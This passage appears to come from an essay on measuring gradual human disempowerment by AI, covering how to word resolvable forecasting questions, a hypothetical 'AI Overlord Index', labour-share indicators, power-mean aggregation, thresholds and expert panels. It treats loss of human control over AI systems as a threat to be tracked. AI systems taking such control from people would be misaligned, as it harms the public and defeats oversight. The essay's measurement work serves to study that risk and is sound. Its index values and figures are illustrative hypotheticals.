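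To settle a forecast about a number, forecasters need to know which organisation's figure will be used, since different organisations publish different figures for the same thing. They also need the method of calculation to stay fixed. The UN changed the formula for the Human Development Index in 2010, so a forecast made before then could have referred to a figure that was no longer calculated.

The question also needs a rule for what happens if the publisher revises the figure or stops publishing it. For example, the revision to the American labour share for early 2026 would have changed the answer to whether it was below 54%. A question about a country's *Doing Business* rank in 2025 would have had no answer, because the World Bank had ended the ranking.

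Finally, whoever writes the question should explain why crossing its threshold would matter. This is the hardest part, as two examples show. The first uses a composite index:

> Will the AI Overlord Index for December 2028 be 65 or higher? The answer depends on the first figure that the Bureau of AI publishes for that month. If the Bureau has changed its measures or weights, the old version of the index counts. The question is void if the old version is no longer available or the index has ended.

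The index would reach about 65 by then if it kept rising at the past year's pace. The answer could be yes without any disempowerment, for example if AI agents opened far more code changes but programmers could still reject them.

The answer could also be no even if AI is disempowering people, because laws that nobody enforces still lower the index. If the score before the discount for AI rules rises to 75, the index is 66.2 and the answer is yes when the gauge of rules is at 39, but the index is 61.5 and the answer is no when the gauge is at 60.

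The second question uses a component:

> Will the American labour share in the nonfarm business sector be below 50% in the fourth quarter of 2030? The answer depends on the first figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for that quarter, regardless of later revisions. If the Bureau has stopped publishing the series or changed its definition, the question is void.

If the share keeps falling by 1.7% a year, it will be about 49% by then. The answer could be yes because firms raised their prices faster than wages, even if AI replaced no one. It could be no if many companies acted like the bank that replaced its analysts with AI and paid the savings to executives.

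The component question is still easier to interpret. If the answer is yes, people can agree that workers receive less than half of the sector's income, even if they disagree about why. A yes on the composite question could come from many different combinations of changes.

Forecasters could also estimate how informative either question is. Suppose they give a 10% chance that an independent panel will find in 2040 that people can no longer take back control from AI systems, and consider yes and no equally likely answers to the labour share question. If a yes would raise their estimate to 12% and a no would lower it to 8%, they would learn little from the answer. If the estimates would instead be 18% and 2%, the labour share would be a valuable early warning. These estimates would be opinions about the link, and forecasters have no past cases of disempowerment by AI to check them against.

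A forecasting question about whether hospitals or benefits offices could work without their AI systems would be closer to what people fear losing. But no statistical office publishes the results of drills that test this, so forecasters would have no data to resolve the question.

### Between one number and many

Compilers can choose a design between an unexplained index and an unranked list. The table shows four such designs applied to the earlier example. In that example, a country's score for delegation improved from 60 in year A to 40 in year B, its score for lost labour share worsened from 10 to 25, and its oversight gap stayed at 30.

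| Design | Year A | Year B | What someone who reads only the headline misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with its parts shown | 33.3 | 31.7 | Workers' share of income fell |
| Worst domain | 60, delegation | 40, delegation | Workers' share of income fell |
| Thresholds of 50, 20 and 40 | Delegation is over its limit | Lost labour share is over its limit | How far each score is from its limit |
| Expert panel | A grade with reasons | A grade with reasons | Whether another panel would agree |

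The easiest of these is to publish the average with its parts. Fleurbaey says the parts should be as prominent as the headline number, because when that number gets worse everyone wants to know why. He also thinks compilers should start from a theory of what they want to measure and derive the parts from it, instead of listing domains and then looking for weights to combine them. The design depends on readers looking past the headline number, and the history of the Human Development Index suggests that many won't. Its reports always contained the tables, but after ten years Sen still felt the need to warn people against concentrating on the index.

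The second design reports only the domain in which people have lost the most influence. Fleurbaey describes a similar rule for people, on which strict egalitarians judge a society by its worst-off members. He also gives a formula that covers the options between an average and the worst case:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

This is one of the power means that Essex and colleagues applied to temperature. In Fleurbaey's version, uᵢ is the well-being of person i, but someone compiling an index could instead use the influence people have kept in domain i. In year A those scores are 40, 90 and 70. With ρ = 0, W is the ordinary average, 66.7. With ρ = 2, W is 59.5, and as ρ grows, W approaches the lowest score, 40.

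A rule that gives extra weight to the worst domain fits the theory of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect losses in one area to spread to the others. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* warns that simple averages of well-being measures can hide structural weaknesses, because one factor often limits what the others can achieve. It recommends methods in which a good result only partly makes up for a bad one.

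Reporting only the worst domain avoids weights, but the scores still need a common scale, since someone has to decide that 60 for delegation is worse than 25 for lost labour share. Measurement error also tends to push the worst score upward. Suppose the true score is 40 in every domain and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The worst of three measured scores will be about 44 on average, and the worst of ten about 48. Whoever compiles the index could therefore make the headline number look worse by adding more domains.

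Separate thresholds need neither weights nor a common scale, because each domain can keep its own unit. A government might require reviewers to catch at least half of planted errors and hospitals to manage for a day without AI. Kelley and Simmons's results suggest that governments respond strongly when they fall below a clear threshold, which supports using thresholds more than using an average. But somebody has to justify each threshold, and organisations have little reason to do better than the minimum. Chance could also easily explain why some reviewers pass by catching 51% of errors while others fail with 49%.

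The expert panel would read all the indicators and publish a grade. Unlike the people who set the Doomsday Clock, its members could each publish a separate grade, so readers could see whether an overall grade of 50 meant general agreement or a split between 20 and 80. At each meeting, the panel could also regrade an earlier year's data without knowing which year it came from. If it gave the 2027 data a worse grade in 2030 than it had in 2027, readers would know the panel had become stricter and could allow for that when comparing the two years.
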